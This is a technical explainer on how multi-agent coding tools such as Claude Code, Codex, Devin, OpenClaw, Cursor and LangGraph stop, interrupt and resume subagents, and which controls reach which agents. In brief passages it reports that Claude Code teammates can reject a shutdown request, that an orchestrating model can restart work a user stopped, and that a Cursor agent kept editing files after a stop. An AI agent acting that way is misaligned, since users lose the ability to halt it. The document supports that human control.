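The Responses API, OpenAI's general interface for calling its models, has its own version of subagents, which was in beta for the GPT-5.6 models as of July 2026. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide for this API lists six actions the models can take, including `interrupt_agent`, which ends another agent's turn but keeps that agent's history. `list_agents` shows each agent's status and latest task message. If two similar reviews were running, an orchestrating model could use those messages to work out which one the user meant. This is harder with Deep Agents' task records.

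OpenAI automatically adds instructions on how to create agents, give them tasks and send them messages, but not on how to interrupt them. A model that tried to stop a subagent with `send_message` would only add text to the subagent's queue.

The application can stop the whole group without asking a model if the agents use functions that the application runs itself. Over ordinary HTTP, a response ends once every active agent has either finished or paused to wait for such a function. The paused agents can't continue until the application sends the results in a new request. If the user presses stop, the application can withhold that request, and the paused agents, including any nested subagents, stay paused.

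This stop can be slow, because the response stays open for all the agents while any one of them is still searching the web with OpenAI's own tools. It also doesn't work in the hosted Agents API, where subagents can't use application functions.

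## What does each stop key in Claude Code reach?

As of late November 2026, Claude Code has no single control that stops everything it is running. Esc interrupts the conversation on the user's screen, other keys stop one background subagent or all of them, and sessions without a terminal have their own stop commands. Besides these runtime stops, the model has tools for stopping and redirecting other agents, though one kind of agent can refuse the model's requests.

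### Foreground and background subagents

Claude Code calls an inline subagent a foreground subagent. Fork mode, a default setting, keeps the model from starting foreground subagents from the main conversation in an interactive session. It also lets the model start forks, which are subagents that begin with a copy of the whole conversation. Users can also start a fork with `/subtask`. The stop controls treat a fork like any other background subagent.

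According to Anthropic, a user can get foreground subagents back by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_FORK_SUBAGENT` to `0`, restarting Claude Code and asking the model to wait for the result. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_BACKGROUND_TASKS` to `1` makes the model wait for every subagent, but also turns off background commands.

Suppose the developer in the release example uses Claude Code with its default settings, and A, B and C are ordinary subagents in one session. All three run in the background. Their results reach the orchestrator as notifications in later turns, so the orchestrator may finish its turn while all three are still working.

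### Esc

Esc interrupts the current response or tool call. A foreground subagent is the current tool call, so Esc ends it. According to Anthropic's description of the built-in tools (as of 22 October 2026), this also stops any command the subagent left running in the background.

Anthropic's guides to subagents and interactive mode don't specify whether pressing Esc in the main conversation stops background subagents. It probably doesn't, because the tool call that started the subagent has already returned, so Esc can't interrupt it. Claude Code also has a separate shortcut for killing background subagents, which would have little purpose if Esc did the same job. A user can check by opening `/tasks` after pressing Esc.

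In the release example, Esc would probably leave A, B and C working. If the orchestrator had already finished its turn, Esc would have nothing to interrupt. Once A finished, its result would go to the orchestrator, which might continue a release that the developer thought was over.

Pressing Esc can also start new work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps any messages the user queued while the model was busy and sends them as soon as the user presses Esc. A queued "then update the website" would start a new turn immediately after Esc ended the current one. A user who wants a full stop can first take back queued messages by pressing Up from the first line of the input box.

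What Esc does also depends on where the user is in the program:

| Where the user presses Esc | What happens |
|---|---|
| Main conversation, while the model is working | The turn ends, and any queued messages go out |
| A background subagent's permission prompt | Claude Code denies one tool call, and the subagent continues |
| The panel that lists subagents | The cursor returns to the input box |
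| A teammate's transcript | That teammate's turn ends |
| Agent view, the list of background sessions | A panel closes, the input clears or the list closes, and the sessions keep running |

The effect of Esc is easiest to misread at a permission prompt. If B asks for permission to publish a test package and the developer presses Esc, intending to stop everything, Esc rejects only that call and B keeps working.

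### Ctrl+C and leaving the program

In its shortcut table of 30 May 2026, Anthropic describes Ctrl+C as the standard interrupt, which cancels the current input or the text the model is generating. The description does not include stopping background subagents.

Exiting a regular session, for example with Ctrl+D, does stop running subagents. Claude Code first shows a warning that their work will stop, with the option "Move to background and exit", which returns the user to the command line but keeps the session running, along with any subagents that can move with it. A user who wants the work to stop needs to decline this option.

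### Killing one background subagent, or all of them

Pressing Ctrl+X followed by Ctrl+K twice within three seconds kills every background subagent in the session. The repetition prevents accidents. Up to 20 subagents can run at once by default, so this can be much faster than stopping them one by one. The shortcut comes from the May table and may have changed in later versions.

The shortcut's description mentions only background subagents. If the orchestrating model is mid-turn, it may continue and start replacement subagents. A safer order is to take back any queued messages, press Esc, and then use the shortcut.

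To stop only B, the developer can select it in the panel below the input box and press `x`, or do the same in `/tasks`, which also lists background commands. None of these controls involves a model.

Stopping a subagent may not stop the commands it started. A command that a background subagent leaves running can continue after the subagent gives its final answer, and in an interactive local session it has no time limit. Anthropic doesn't specify what happens to such a command if the user kills the subagent before it finishes. If B had started its tests as a background command, the developer should look for them in `/tasks` and stop them there.

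On macOS and Linux, stopping the command itself also ends processes that have detached from its shell, according to Anthropic. If an agent was waiting for the command, the agent continues.

The user can also redirect a background subagent without going through the orchestrator. Pressing Enter on the subagent's row opens its transcript, and typing there sends messages to that subagent. Normally, a message waits for the current tool call to finish. Since version 2.1.286, if the command or nested subagent that the agent is waiting for can be moved to the background, sending the message with Ctrl+Enter moves it there, and the agent reads the message at once. The developer could tell B to skip the slow tests without waiting six minutes, but the tests would keep running until B or the developer stopped them.

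### Subagents started by other subagents

A subagent can start subagents of its own, up to three layers below the main conversation. In an interactive session, the parent waits for its children's reports before it finishes, even if the children run in the background.

Anthropic doesn't specify whether stopping a parent stops its children. If a parent is waiting for a child that runs as its current tool call, a stop would probably end both, as Esc does in the main conversation. It's less clear whether a stop would end a child running in the background. When a program runs Claude Code through the Agent SDK with fork mode off, nested subagents start in the background and can outlast their parent, in which case they report to the main conversation. A child's run therefore doesn't have to end with its parent's, at least when the parent finishes normally.

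The panel displays nested subagents as a tree and shows beside each parent how many of its descendants are still listed. A user who stops a parent should check whether its children are still running and press `x` on any that are. The kill-all shortcut probably covers nested subagents in the background, because its description includes every background subagent in the session.

### `TaskStop` and `SendMessage`

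The orchestrator can stop a background subagent by calling `TaskStop` and give it new instructions with `SendMessage`. A user can therefore type a request such as "stop the dependency review", and the orchestrator can relay it by calling `TaskStop`. Background subagents also have both tools.

A subagent treats a message from the agent that launched it as a normal instruction, even if the message changes the subagent's direction partway through a task. It does not treat a message from any agent, including its parent, as the user's approval of a pending permission request.

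A new subagent may take a name that an older one used, which can cause mistakes. `SendMessage` checks for this within a conversation. If the name now belongs to a different agent, Claude Code does not deliver the message and reports which agent has the name, so the model can retry with the older agent's ID.

A stop by the model is easier to reverse than one by the developer. If the model stops C with `TaskStop` and later sends it a message, C resumes in the background. If the developer stops C with `x` in `/tasks`, Claude Code rejects the model's message and reports that the agent was cancelled. The model can still start a new subagent on the same review, so the developer should also tell it that the work is no longer wanted.

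Anthropic's description leaves unclear when this protection ends. For 30 seconds after the stop, C's row stays in the panel, and the developer can resume C by typing into its transcript. "After that", a message from the model can resume C again. This most likely means after the developer has resumed C, but if it means after the row disappears, the protection lasts only 30 seconds. Anthropic also doesn't say whether subagents killed with Ctrl+X Ctrl+K get the same protection, since it mentions only `x` in `/tasks` and the equivalent request from a program.

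### Shutdown requests in agent teams

An agent team is a group of Claude Code sessions in which one session, the lead, starts and coordinates the others. Each teammate has its own conversation and can exchange messages with the rest of the team. The feature is experimental and off by default. Once a user turns it on, the model can create teammates without being asked, because almost any subagent it starts from the main conversation of an interactive session becomes a teammate if the model gives it a name.

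To end a teammate's session gracefully, the user asks the lead to shut it down, and the lead sends the teammate a shutdown request. The teammate can approve the request and exit, or reject it and explain why, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* (as of 24 October 2026), so the shutdown requires both models to cooperate.

Claude Code reports the request as sent only if it has written the message to the teammate's mailbox, a file on the user's computer. If the write fails, for example because the disk is full, the lead receives an error. A successful write doesn't show that the teammate has read the request or agreed to it.

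Refusing to stop can be useful when a teammate is halfway through a change, but the user can stop it anyway. When teammates run inside the main terminal, which is the default, the user can select one in the panel and press `x` to stop it. Opening its transcript and pressing Esc ends only the current turn and leaves the teammate available for more work. If each teammate has its own pane, the user can click into the pane and control that session directly.

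Anthropic warns that agent teams have known limitations in how they shut down. For a stop that can't wait, `x` is the better choice.

### Background sessions and the supervisor

A background session is a complete Claude Code conversation that runs without a terminal. The user starts, watches and stops these sessions in agent view, a list that opens with the command `claude agents`. A separate program called the supervisor runs the sessions, so they continue after the user closes agent view or the terminal.

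There are several ways to stop one:

- pressing Ctrl+X on its row in agent view
- running `claude stop` with the session's ID from the command line
- typing `/stop` inside the session
- sending `/stop` as a reply from agent view, without opening the session

The reply has to be exactly `/stop`. Claude Code then stops the session at once and doesn't pass the text to the model. A longer reply, such as "please stop", joins the session's message queue if the model is working.

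`/exit` and a double Ctrl+C end a regular session, but in a background session they only close the user's view of it. A single Ctrl+C still cancels the current response. `/status` shows which kind of session the user is in.

Pressing Ctrl+X again within two seconds deletes the session, even if the first press failed to stop it. According to Anthropic, if Claude created a separate working copy of the project for that session, agent view deletes that copy too, including any uncommitted changes. Claude Code may refuse the deletion, for instance if the copy contains commits that exist nowhere else.

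Killing the session's process from outside doesn't reliably stop the session either, because the supervisor restarts a process that exits unexpectedly. If the user had moved the session to the background from an open conversation, the supervisor marks it as stopped instead.

Subagents don't appear as separate rows in agent view, so the user has to open the session to stop one. Stopping the whole session may not end them permanently, because when a session's process stops or restarts, its background subagents and the background commands started by its main conversation carry over to its next process. Anthropic doesn't list an exception for sessions that the user stopped, or specify whether subagents keep working before the next process starts. Deleting the session stops everything it carried over. A user who wants the work to end with the process can set `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_BG_EXIT_HANDOFF`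 to `1`.

### Work that starts again after a stop

A Claude Code release note from July 2026 records a fault in which background sessions re-ran a turn that the user had cancelled with Esc. Such a fault could arise when the supervisor restarts a session that has stopped responding, because the restarted session normally continues its interrupted response. Without a record of whether a crash or the user ended that response, the session could repeat work that the user had cancelled.

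Moving an open conversation to the background with the left arrow key can cause a related problem. Claude Code usually waits about ten seconds for the current tool to finish. If a shell command is still running after that, Claude Code stops it and moves the session anyway. The new session has no record that the command started, so the model may run it again and, for example, publish a package twice. Pressing Ctrl+B first avoids this by turning the command into a background task that moves with the session.

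During the move, Claude Code keeps waiting for foreground subagents after the ten seconds are up. If the user presses the left arrow again to hurry it, those subagents restart from the beginning.

### Stopping a session from another program

In the Python version of the Claude Agent SDK, a call to `query()` starts a new session by default, according to Anthropic's May 2026 documentation, so a program can't stop a running session by calling `query()` again with the word "stop". Versions of the SDK from late 2025 had an `interrupt()` method for this, on the `ClaudeSDKClient` object in Python and on the running query in TypeScript. TypeScript programs could also supply an abort controller when starting a query.

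These calls act on the session's current work, and developers should test whether they also end background subagents. To stop a particular subagent, the program sends a `stop_task` request. This has the same effect as a user pressing `x` in `/tasks`, so the model can't revive the subagent just by sending it a message. A stop button could interrupt the session and then send `stop_task` for each subagent still running.

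The program needs an accurate list of those subagents. A resumed subagent keeps its old ID and appears as running again in the SDK's task events, so a program that permanently drops an ID when the task first completes would miss the resumed run.

In unattended sessions, including those started through the SDK, Claude Code stops a background command after 30 minutes by default, in case it has been forgotten. The model can ask for up to two hours when it starts the command. This limit dates from version 2.1.285 and applies only to commands, so a subagent's own loop can run for longer.

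### Which control reaches which subagent

The table combines documented behaviour with the inferences above, which are marked "probably". "Unclear" means that Anthropic's description of the control isn't enough to determine what happens.

| Control | Foreground subagent | Background subagent | Teammate | Does a model decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esc in the main conversation | Stops | Probably continues | Probably continues | No |
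| Ctrl+X Ctrl+K, twice | Probably continues | Stops | Unclear | No |
| `x` on a selected agent | Unclear | Stops | Stops | No |
| `TaskStop` | Unclear | Stops | Unclear | Yes |
| Shutdown request | Not applicable | Not applicable | Stops if it agrees | Yes, two models |
| Exiting a regular session | Stops | Stops, unless the user moves the session to the background | Unclear | No |
| Stopping a background session | Stops | May carry over to the next process | Unclear | No |
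| Deleting a background session | Stops | Stops | Unclear | No |

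## How do other coding assistants stop parallel subagents?

Of Codex, Cursor, Devin's command-line tool and OpenClaw, only OpenClaw documents a single command that cancels the orchestrator and all its running subagents. Interrupting Devin pauses its subagents until the user's next message. Interrupting Codex probably leaves its subagents running. Cursor's editor has a "Stop All" button, but Cursor's guide to subagents doesn't mention it.

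| | Does one action stop everything? | Can the user stop one subagent? | Does the model have a stop tool? | Can a stopped subagent continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Probably not | Yes, by asking the orchestrator | Yes | Probably |
| Cursor | Unclear | The editor has a button for each | Unclear | Unclear, but a finished one can |
| Devin | It pauses everything | Yes | Apparently not | Yes |
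| OpenClaw | Yes, `/stop` | Yes | Unclear | Yes, with a new instruction |

### Interrupting and steering Codex

Codex runs each subagent in its own thread, with its own history and turns. When the user presses Ctrl+C or Esc in the main conversation, Codex cancels the orchestrator's current turn, which can contain many steps. OpenAI says that an application controlling Codex then receives a `turn/completed` event with the turn's final status. The application can therefore wait for this event before telling the user that the orchestrator has stopped.

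A message typed during a turn steers the orchestrator and doesn't go to its subagents. If the developer in the release example types "skip the slow tests", B receives the instruction only if the orchestrator passes it on.

OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to Codex (as of June 2026), tells users to ask Codex to steer a subagent, stop it or close its thread once it has finished. In this documented method, the main model passes the user's stop request to the subagent. Only one model has to pass it on by default, because subagents can't start further subagents. The command `/agent` switches to a subagent's thread so the user can inspect it, but the guide doesn't specify whether pressing Ctrl+C there would interrupt that subagent.

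In June, Codex started subagents only when a user asked for them. By September, OpenAI said that Codex's Ultra setting could delegate work without a request. A user who presses Ctrl+C may therefore not know there are subagents to stop.

### The tools Codex's model uses

Shi's *Codex Source Dive (III)* describes the tools based on Codex's source code. The model addresses each subagent by a path, such as `/root/test_worker`.

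| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `spawn_agent` | Creates a subagent's thread and sends it a task |
| `send_message` | Puts a message in a subagent's mailbox without starting a turn |
| `followup_task` | Sends more work and can start a new turn if the subagent is idle |
| `wait_agent` | Waits for a message or a change of status |
| `interrupt_agent` | Cancels a subagent's current turn |
| `list_agents` | Lists the agents in the tree |

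An interrupted subagent keeps its thread, so the model can probably continue the work with `followup_task`. A readable path should be easier for a model to copy correctly than the long task IDs in Deep Agents.

*The Codex Agents Dashboard* (Vaughan, 2026) lists `close_agent` where Shi lists `interrupt_agent`. The *Subagents* page of a third-party Elixir library describes an older set that had `send_input`, `resume_agent` and `close_agent`. The difference could matter to a user who wants to pause a subagent without discarding it.

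The set of tools can also depend on the model. In *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning*, a July 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, a user found that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used version 2 of the tools even with that version turned off. GPT-5.6 Luna was listed with version 1. Developers who rely on the model to stop subagents should check which tools it has.

### What a Codex interrupt does to running subagents

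OpenAI's guide doesn't specify what happens to running subagents when the user interrupts the orchestrator. They probably continue, because each runs its own turns and Shi describes `interrupt_agent` as cancelling one target's turn. Shi says that archiving or deleting a thread can apply to all its descendants, but doesn't describe an interrupt that does. Shi's account is one reader's description of code that changes often. A developer can check whether the subagents continue by interrupting the orchestrator and then looking at their threads with `/agent`.

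Suppose A, B and C are Codex subagents and the orchestrator is waiting for them. The developer presses Ctrl+C, which ends the orchestrator's turn but probably not the subagents' turns. The developer then types "stop all three subagents". The orchestrator is now idle, so its model receives the message at once and can call `interrupt_agent` three times. This should take seconds if the model interprets the message correctly. Without the Ctrl+C, the message might have to wait until `wait_agent` returned.

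B's test command may still be running after that. Codex can run long commands in background terminals. An interrupt used to end these too, but that surprised people who were running local web servers, so friel-openai changed it, according to a code change recorded in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of Codex. An interrupt now leaves background terminals running, and the user ends them with `/stop`, which is for stopping terminals, not agents.

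### Other stop controls in Codex

Codex 0.150.0, released on 26 August 2026, can run a script whenever a user interrupts the orchestrator. This "interrupt hook" runs after Codex has signalled the turn to stop and before the user gets the prompt back (Vaughan, 2026, *Interrupt Hooks and Task @ Mentions in Codex CLI v0.150.0*). The script has one second to finish by default and three at most, because a user who has just pressed Ctrl+C doesn't want to wait.

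The hook is of limited use for stopping subagents. Codex gives the script the IDs of the session and the interrupted turn, but no list of subagents, so the script would have to find A, B and C itself. The hook also never runs when a subagent is interrupted. A company that uses it to record every stop would log the developer's Ctrl+C but not the three `interrupt_agent` calls that followed.

The same release lets a user mention another running task by name, as in "@auth-refactor, what have you changed so far?" The agent that receives the message can contact that task, which gives the user another way to relay a stop, but the model has to work out which task the name refers to. Codex generates titles for unnamed tasks, and Vaughan warns that two similar titles could lead to the wrong task.

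The `codex agents` dashboard, added in version 0.149.0, lets the user stop a running task from a list. Developers would need to test whether this also stops the task's subagents.

For large batches, Codex has an experimental tool that starts one subagent for each row of a spreadsheet. Each subagent has a time limit, 30 minutes by default, so a forgotten one can't run indefinitely.

### Devin pauses its subagents

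When a user interrupts the main agent in Devin's command-line tool, its subagents "park with their state intact" and resume when the user sends the next message, according to Devin's guide to subagents (as of 1 December 2026). A developer can therefore interrupt the release, correct the orchestrator's instructions and let the three subagents continue without losing their work.

This is less convenient for someone who wants to end the work. The guide lists no exception for unrelated messages, so if the developer came back an hour later to ask what an error message meant, the tests and the dependency review could start again.

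To cancel one subagent, the user opens the subagent panel and presses `x`. The guide describes this for running subagents but doesn't specify whether it works on parked ones, so it may be safer to cancel subagents before interrupting the main agent. Pressing Esc twice also cancels a foreground subagent, as does Ctrl+C if the input box is empty. If the box contains text, the first Ctrl+C only clears it, and the user has to press Ctrl+C again to cancel the subagent.

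The model apparently can't cancel a subagent. Turning subagents off removes two tools, `run_subagent` and `read_subagent`, and neither name suggests that the tool can stop a subagent. A user who types "stop the dependency review" should check the panel to see whether the review has stopped.

The user can ask the main agent to resume a cancelled subagent with a new prompt, and the subagent continues where it left off. Background subagents can't ask for permission, so Devin automatically denies any action the user hasn't already allowed. A cancelled subagent always resumes in the foreground, where the user can approve the actions Devin denied.

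### OpenClaw's `/stop` and its narrower stops

Earlier versions of OpenClaw let users end a subagent with `/subagents stop` or `/subagents kill`. By September 2026, OpenClaw's *Sub-agent slash command* listed only `list`, `log` and `info`, which inspect subagents without changing them. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* (as of November 2026), users can still stop one subagent by pressing Stop on its page, if they have permission and OpenClaw reports that the run can be aborted.

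The general stop cascades to subagents. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* (as of October 2026) distinguishes several requests. The first is a chat command, and programs that connect to the Gateway, OpenClaw's central server process, can also send the others.

| Request | Effect on subagents | Effect on queued messages |
|---|---|---|
| `/stop` in the orchestrator's chat | Cancels all active subagents and their descendants | Clears the queue |
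| Stop, or `chat.abort`, for one run | Cancels that run's subagents and their descendants | Leaves unrelated messages in the queue |
| `chat.abort` without a run ID | None | Not specified |
| `sessions.abort` for the whole session | Requests cancellation of all descendants | Clears the queue only with `clearQueued: true` |

Developers could easily miss the behavior in the third row. A stop button that called `chat.abort` without the run ID would stop the orchestrator but leave A, B and C running.

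`/stop` also handles several cases that other products leave unspecified. If A had finished just before the stop, its result would stay available but wouldn't start the orchestrator again. OpenClaw cleans up ordinary commands the subagents started, so B's tests should end too, unless B had started them with `background: true`. After the Gateway restarts, OpenClaw normally resumes unfinished subagents, but not those a user has stopped.

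If a cancellation fails, OpenClaw reports an error with the number of subagents that stopped and the number that didn't. It advises inspecting the remaining runs with `subagents`, a tool available to the model, before retrying. The advice doesn't make clear whether the model can also cancel them with that tool.

A stopped subagent's conversation normally remains, and the orchestrator can send it a new instruction. Doing so restores the conversation but doesn't rerun the interrupted command.

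This describes what OpenClaw's developers intend, and independent tests would be better evidence. But `/stop` is a command for the runtime, whereas the typed orders in the OpenClaw email case probably reached it as ordinary text. Users need to send `/stop` explicitly, because subagents continue when the orchestrator finishes or runs out of time.

### What Cursor documents

Cursor's *Subagents* (as of 30 November 2026) explains how to start foreground and background subagents, and how to run one on Cursor's cloud machines. It doesn't describe how to stop them or what happens to them when the user stops the main agent.

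According to the guide, each subagent has an ID, and the user can ask the main agent to use it to resume the subagent with its history intact. The guide mentions this for subagents that have completed, so it is unclear whether it works after a stop. If a subagent fails, the main agent receives an error and can try again. Developers should check that the main agent doesn't treat a subagent they stopped as a failed one and restart it.

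Stopping may also work differently in Cursor's editor and its command-line tool. In a reply to the spring 2026 forum question *Does cursor acp support subagent run in background?*, Cursor confirmed that background subagents worked properly only in the editor. In the command-line tool, the main agent had to wait for them, as it would for an inline subagent.

### When Cursor's display is wrong

Much of what is publicly known about Cursor's stop buttons comes from complaints on its forum. They describe two faults that look alike to the user. Either the subagents have finished but Cursor still shows them as running, or the agent continues after the user presses stop.

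Cassio_Sasaya's *Zombie "Working" subagent tasks cannot be stopped or dismissed* (2026) is an example of the first. In Cursor 3.9.8, subagents stayed in the "Working" panel after they had ended. "Stop All" and the individual stop buttons did nothing, and restarting Cursor didn't clear the list. But the subagents' transcripts recorded that their turns had ended successfully, and the user found no running processes. The diagnosis isn't fully independent, because a Cursor agent helped with it. Cursor replied that its developers had seen the problem the week before and filed an internal bug report.

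In July, two users described similar faults in *Subagent panel stuck on "Starting up"; Stop All does nothing*. One user's panel still showed three subagents as "Starting up" about two hours after they had returned their results. The main agent had already used those results to write a plan and carry it out. Reloading the window cleared the panel for this user, but the other, Krister Laag, found that only starting a new chat worked reliably.

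Cursor's fullest explanation concerns its command-line tool. In *CLI: GPT-5.6 Sol starts tons of tasks, and they never finish*, from August 2026, a user found about 40 tasks after an overnight run, most of them apparently stalled. Cursor replied that the subagents had most likely finished. If a call that starts a subagent is interrupted or retried partway through, a placeholder can stay in the task list and show as running. Pressing `k` doesn't stop foreground tasks, and `/clear` doesn't remove the placeholders, so the user has to restart the session. Cursor also asked the user to report back if any work was missing.

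In these cases "Stop All" had no running subagent to stop. The false entries still matter, because a user who often sees them may start to ignore the panel and miss a subagent that is running.

### When the agent survives the stop

*Stopping the agent when it is paused at a terminal command* describes the second fault, in Cursor 2.2.43 (December 2025). The user pressed stop while the agent was waiting for permission to run a command, and the agent continued with its next steps without the command's output. According to a later post in the thread, the agent kept calling tools and changing files after a stop.

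Cursor called this a known issue and said it was working on a fix. In the meantime, it suggested closing the terminal, restarting Cursor or, as a last resort, closing the chat. The forum thread closed without a confirmed fix.

One possible cause is that Cursor treated the stop only as a refusal of the pending command. The user recalled that Cursor had removed a separate button for rejecting a command because the stop button did the same thing. Claude Code behaves similarly when a user presses Esc at a background subagent's permission prompt. The thread concerns a single agent, so it doesn't show whether subagents could also keep running after a stop.

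Forum reports like these show that a fault occurs, but not how often, since people whose stop button works have little reason to post. They also describe particular versions, and the December fault may no longer occur in current ones.

A user can usually tell the two faults apart by looking for new activity. If the transcript has ended, no files are changing and no related processes are running, the display is probably wrong, and reloading the window or starting a new chat may fix it. If new tool calls keep appearing, the agent is still working and the user should close the program or end its processes. Local processes don't show whether a cloud subagent is still working, so the user has to check its transcript and its branch of the project.

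### A mixed case in Antigravity

A display can also show a task as running after it has finished, while a process it left behind is still running. In *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, a user of Google's Antigravity 2.3.1 reported that the program still showed tests as running after they had printed their final result, "49 passed in 10.45s". "Stop Task" and "Cancel Task" had no visible effect.

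The tests appeared to be over, but processes named `log` were still using the processor. Several could build up and take nearly all its remaining capacity until the user ended them by hand. This happened with three different models, which suggests the problem is in Antigravity's own software. The user suspected the part that records a command's output but couldn't confirm it.

Someone who checked only the transcript or the test results would have missed these processes. The user also warned that the agent might start duplicate commands because the earlier ones still seemed active. A wrong display could therefore lead to more work that the stop buttons can't end.

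## Can a stopped run be resumed, and what happens to its subagents?

A program can resume a stopped run if the runtime saved its state. The run continues from the last saved point, which may be minutes before the stop, so it repeats some work. Inline subagents go back to that point with the orchestrator because their work is part of its run. Background subagents have their own runs, and resuming or deleting the orchestrator's run doesn't change them.

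### What LangGraph saves, and when

LangGraph represents an agent as a graph. Each node is a function that reads the agent's state and returns changes to it, and the connections between nodes determine what runs next. The agent loop from the first section needs two nodes, one that calls the model and one that runs the tools.

LangGraph runs a graph in "super-steps". In each one, it runs every node that is due, in parallel if there are several, and saves a checkpoint once they have all finished. LangChain's *Checkpointers* gives the example of a graph that runs `node_a` and then `node_b`. A complete run leaves four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each node. After a crash in `node_b`, the program can continue from the third checkpoint without repeating `node_a`, but `node_b` starts again from its first line.

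Within a super-step, LangGraph also saves each node's output as soon as that node finishes. Suppose the release orchestrator is a LangGraph agent and stops after one minute, when A has returned the release notes and B is still testing. If A and B run in separate nodes, the notes are saved and A shouldn't have to run again. If a single node runs both, that node hasn't finished, so the orchestrator's saved state contains neither result. LangChain describes this recovery for a node that fails, so developers should check that it also works after a cancellation.

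LangGraph's durability setting determines when it writes checkpoints to storage. With `"sync"`, it writes each one before the next super-step starts. With `"async"`, it writes while the next super-step runs, so a crash can occasionally lose a checkpoint. With `"exit"`, it writes only when the graph finishes, fails or pauses for a person, so killing the whole program before then would leave nothing from that run to resume.

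### Pausing with `interrupt()`

When a node calls `interrupt()` to wait for a person's answer, LangGraph raises an exception, which passes up to the runtime. The runtime saves a checkpoint and gives the question to the user's program. If the checkpoints are in a database, the program can exit and someone can answer the next day. To continue, the program calls the graph again with the same thread ID and `Command(resume=answer)`.

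Because the pause is an exception, ordinary error handling can disable it. If a developer puts `interrupt()` inside a `try` block that catches every exception, the block catches the pause too, and the node continues without an answer. A node that was supposed to get approval before publishing a package could then publish it without approval. LangChain advises developers to catch only specific exceptions around the call, or to keep the call outside the `try` block.

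### An email that goes out twice

When the program resumes, LangGraph doesn't return to the line where the node paused. It runs the node again from the beginning, and this time `interrupt()` returns the answer instead of raising an exception. Any earlier code in the node therefore runs twice. Consider a node that emails the team and then asks for approval:

```python
def announce_and_ask(state):
    send_email(TEAM, "Release 2.0 is waiting for approval")
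    approved = interrupt("Publish release 2.0?")
    return {"approved": approved}
```

At 10:00 the node sends the email and pauses. At 14:00 the developer answers yes, and the program resumes the run. The node starts again from its first line and resends the email before it receives the answer, so the team gets another approval request for a release the developer has just approved.

The remedy is to give the email its own node:

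```python
def announce(state):
    send_email(TEAM, "Release 2.0 is waiting for approval")
    return {"announced": True}

def ask(state):
    return {"approved": interrupt("Publish release 2.0?")}
```

If the graph runs `announce` before `ask`, LangGraph saves a checkpoint between them, and resuming repeats only `ask`. The developer could also put the email after `interrupt()`, but an email that requests approval has to go out before the run pauses. A third remedy is to make the action idempotent, so that doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. For example, the code could set an existing database record's status to "waiting" instead of adding a new record each time it runs.

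Separate nodes don't fully prevent repeated actions. If a crash or cancellation happens after the mail server has accepted the email but before `announce` returns, there is no record that the node finished, and resuming sends the email again. For an action that must not happen twice, such as a payment, the code should check an outside record of whether it has already happened.

Asking more than one question in a node adds more repeats. If a node asks in a loop until it gets a valid answer, each resume replays all the earlier rounds. LangChain describes the growth as exponential, but by its own count, $n$ answers cause

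$$1 + 2 + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

replayed rounds, which is quadratic. Five answers would cause 15. The recommended alternative is to ask once per node and connect the node back to itself if the answer is invalid.

LangGraph also matches answers to questions by their order within the node. Suppose a node displays "Publish the package?" only if some condition holds, and then displays "Delete the old version?" The developer answers yes to the first and no to the second. If the condition no longer holds when the node restarts, the node skips the first question, and LangGraph applies the stored "yes" to the question about deletion.

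### Cancelling a run from outside

A stop button has to work at moments the developer didn't plan for. LangSmith Deployment, LangChain's product for running agents on a server, has a separate request for this. LangChain's *How to cancel a run* (as of May 2026) describes two versions, and the default one is also called "interrupt":

| | `interrupt` (default) | `rollback` |
|---|---|---|
| Record of the run | Stays, with the status "interrupted" | Deleted |
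| The run's checkpoints | Stay | Deleted |
| State of the thread | As it was after the last completed step | As it was before the run started |
| Can the run continue? | Yes, from a checkpoint | No |

By default, the cancel request returns before the run has stopped. The run's status may still be "running", so a program that displays "stopped" at that point could be wrong. With `wait=True`, the request returns only after the cancellation is complete.

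When a LangGraph run continues from an earlier checkpoint, it skips the nodes before that checkpoint and reruns the later ones, including their model calls and requests to other services. The model may produce different tool calls the second time. Any later `interrupt()` calls also trigger again, so an approval from the first attempt doesn't automatically cover the second.

LangChain recommends rollback for fully discarding a run "and its effects", but rollback removes only the run's record, its checkpoints and its changes to the thread. It doesn't unsend emails or restore files that the run changed elsewhere. It can also make the model more likely to send an email twice, because it deletes the history that could have shown the model that the email had already been sent. If the developer then asks for the release again, the orchestrator may send a second announcement.

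A program can also cancel several runs in one request by listing their IDs or specifying a status. Cancelling by status applies to all runs with that status, across every thread in the deployment. If several people share a deployment, a stop button that cancelled all "running" runs would stop everyone's work.

Another option, `on_disconnect="cancel"`, cancels the run when the user's program loses its connection. This prevents a forgotten run from continuing after someone closes the application. It also cancels a run if the network drops briefly, so it suits short requests better than work that takes an hour.

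These requests aren't part of the open-source LangGraph framework. In the LangChain forum post *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution*, CxyZyr described an agent with two nested graphs and a stop that cancelled the surrounding Python task. After each stop, some messages were missing from the saved conversation. Someone replied that LangGraph had not yet saved the running node's output and would run that node again on resuming. They knew of no official way to stop a running graph from outside. A developer who uses Python's cancellation can lose less work by making nodes smaller, since each completed node adds a point to resume from.

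### Pauses inside inline subagents

In LangGraph, an inline subagent is a graph that runs inside a node of another graph. If subagent B needs approval to publish a test package and calls `interrupt()`, the pause passes up to the top-level graph, however deeply B is nested. The user's program finds B's question in the orchestrator's result and answers it there. If subagents A and B both pause, each question has its own ID, and the program returns a list that pairs each ID with an answer. With OpenAI's `RunState`, developers have to test whether a nested request also reaches the top level.

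Resuming a run restarts a node at each level. The node that paused in subagent B starts again from its beginning, and so does the orchestrator's node that called B. If the orchestrator's node sent an email just before calling B, it would send the email again, even though the pause happened in B's graph.

Tools that share a node have the same problem. In one of LangChain's examples, a single node runs all the tool calls in a reply, one after another, and the email tool asks for approval. If the model had called a publishing tool and then the email tool, answering the approval request would publish the package again. Developers can avoid this by running each tool call in its own node.

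Whether a subagent can pause at all depends on its `checkpointer` setting. LangChain describes three settings (as of November 2026):

| Setting | Can it pause and resume? | Does it remember earlier calls? | Can the orchestrator call it several times in parallel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per invocation (default) | Yes | No | Yes |
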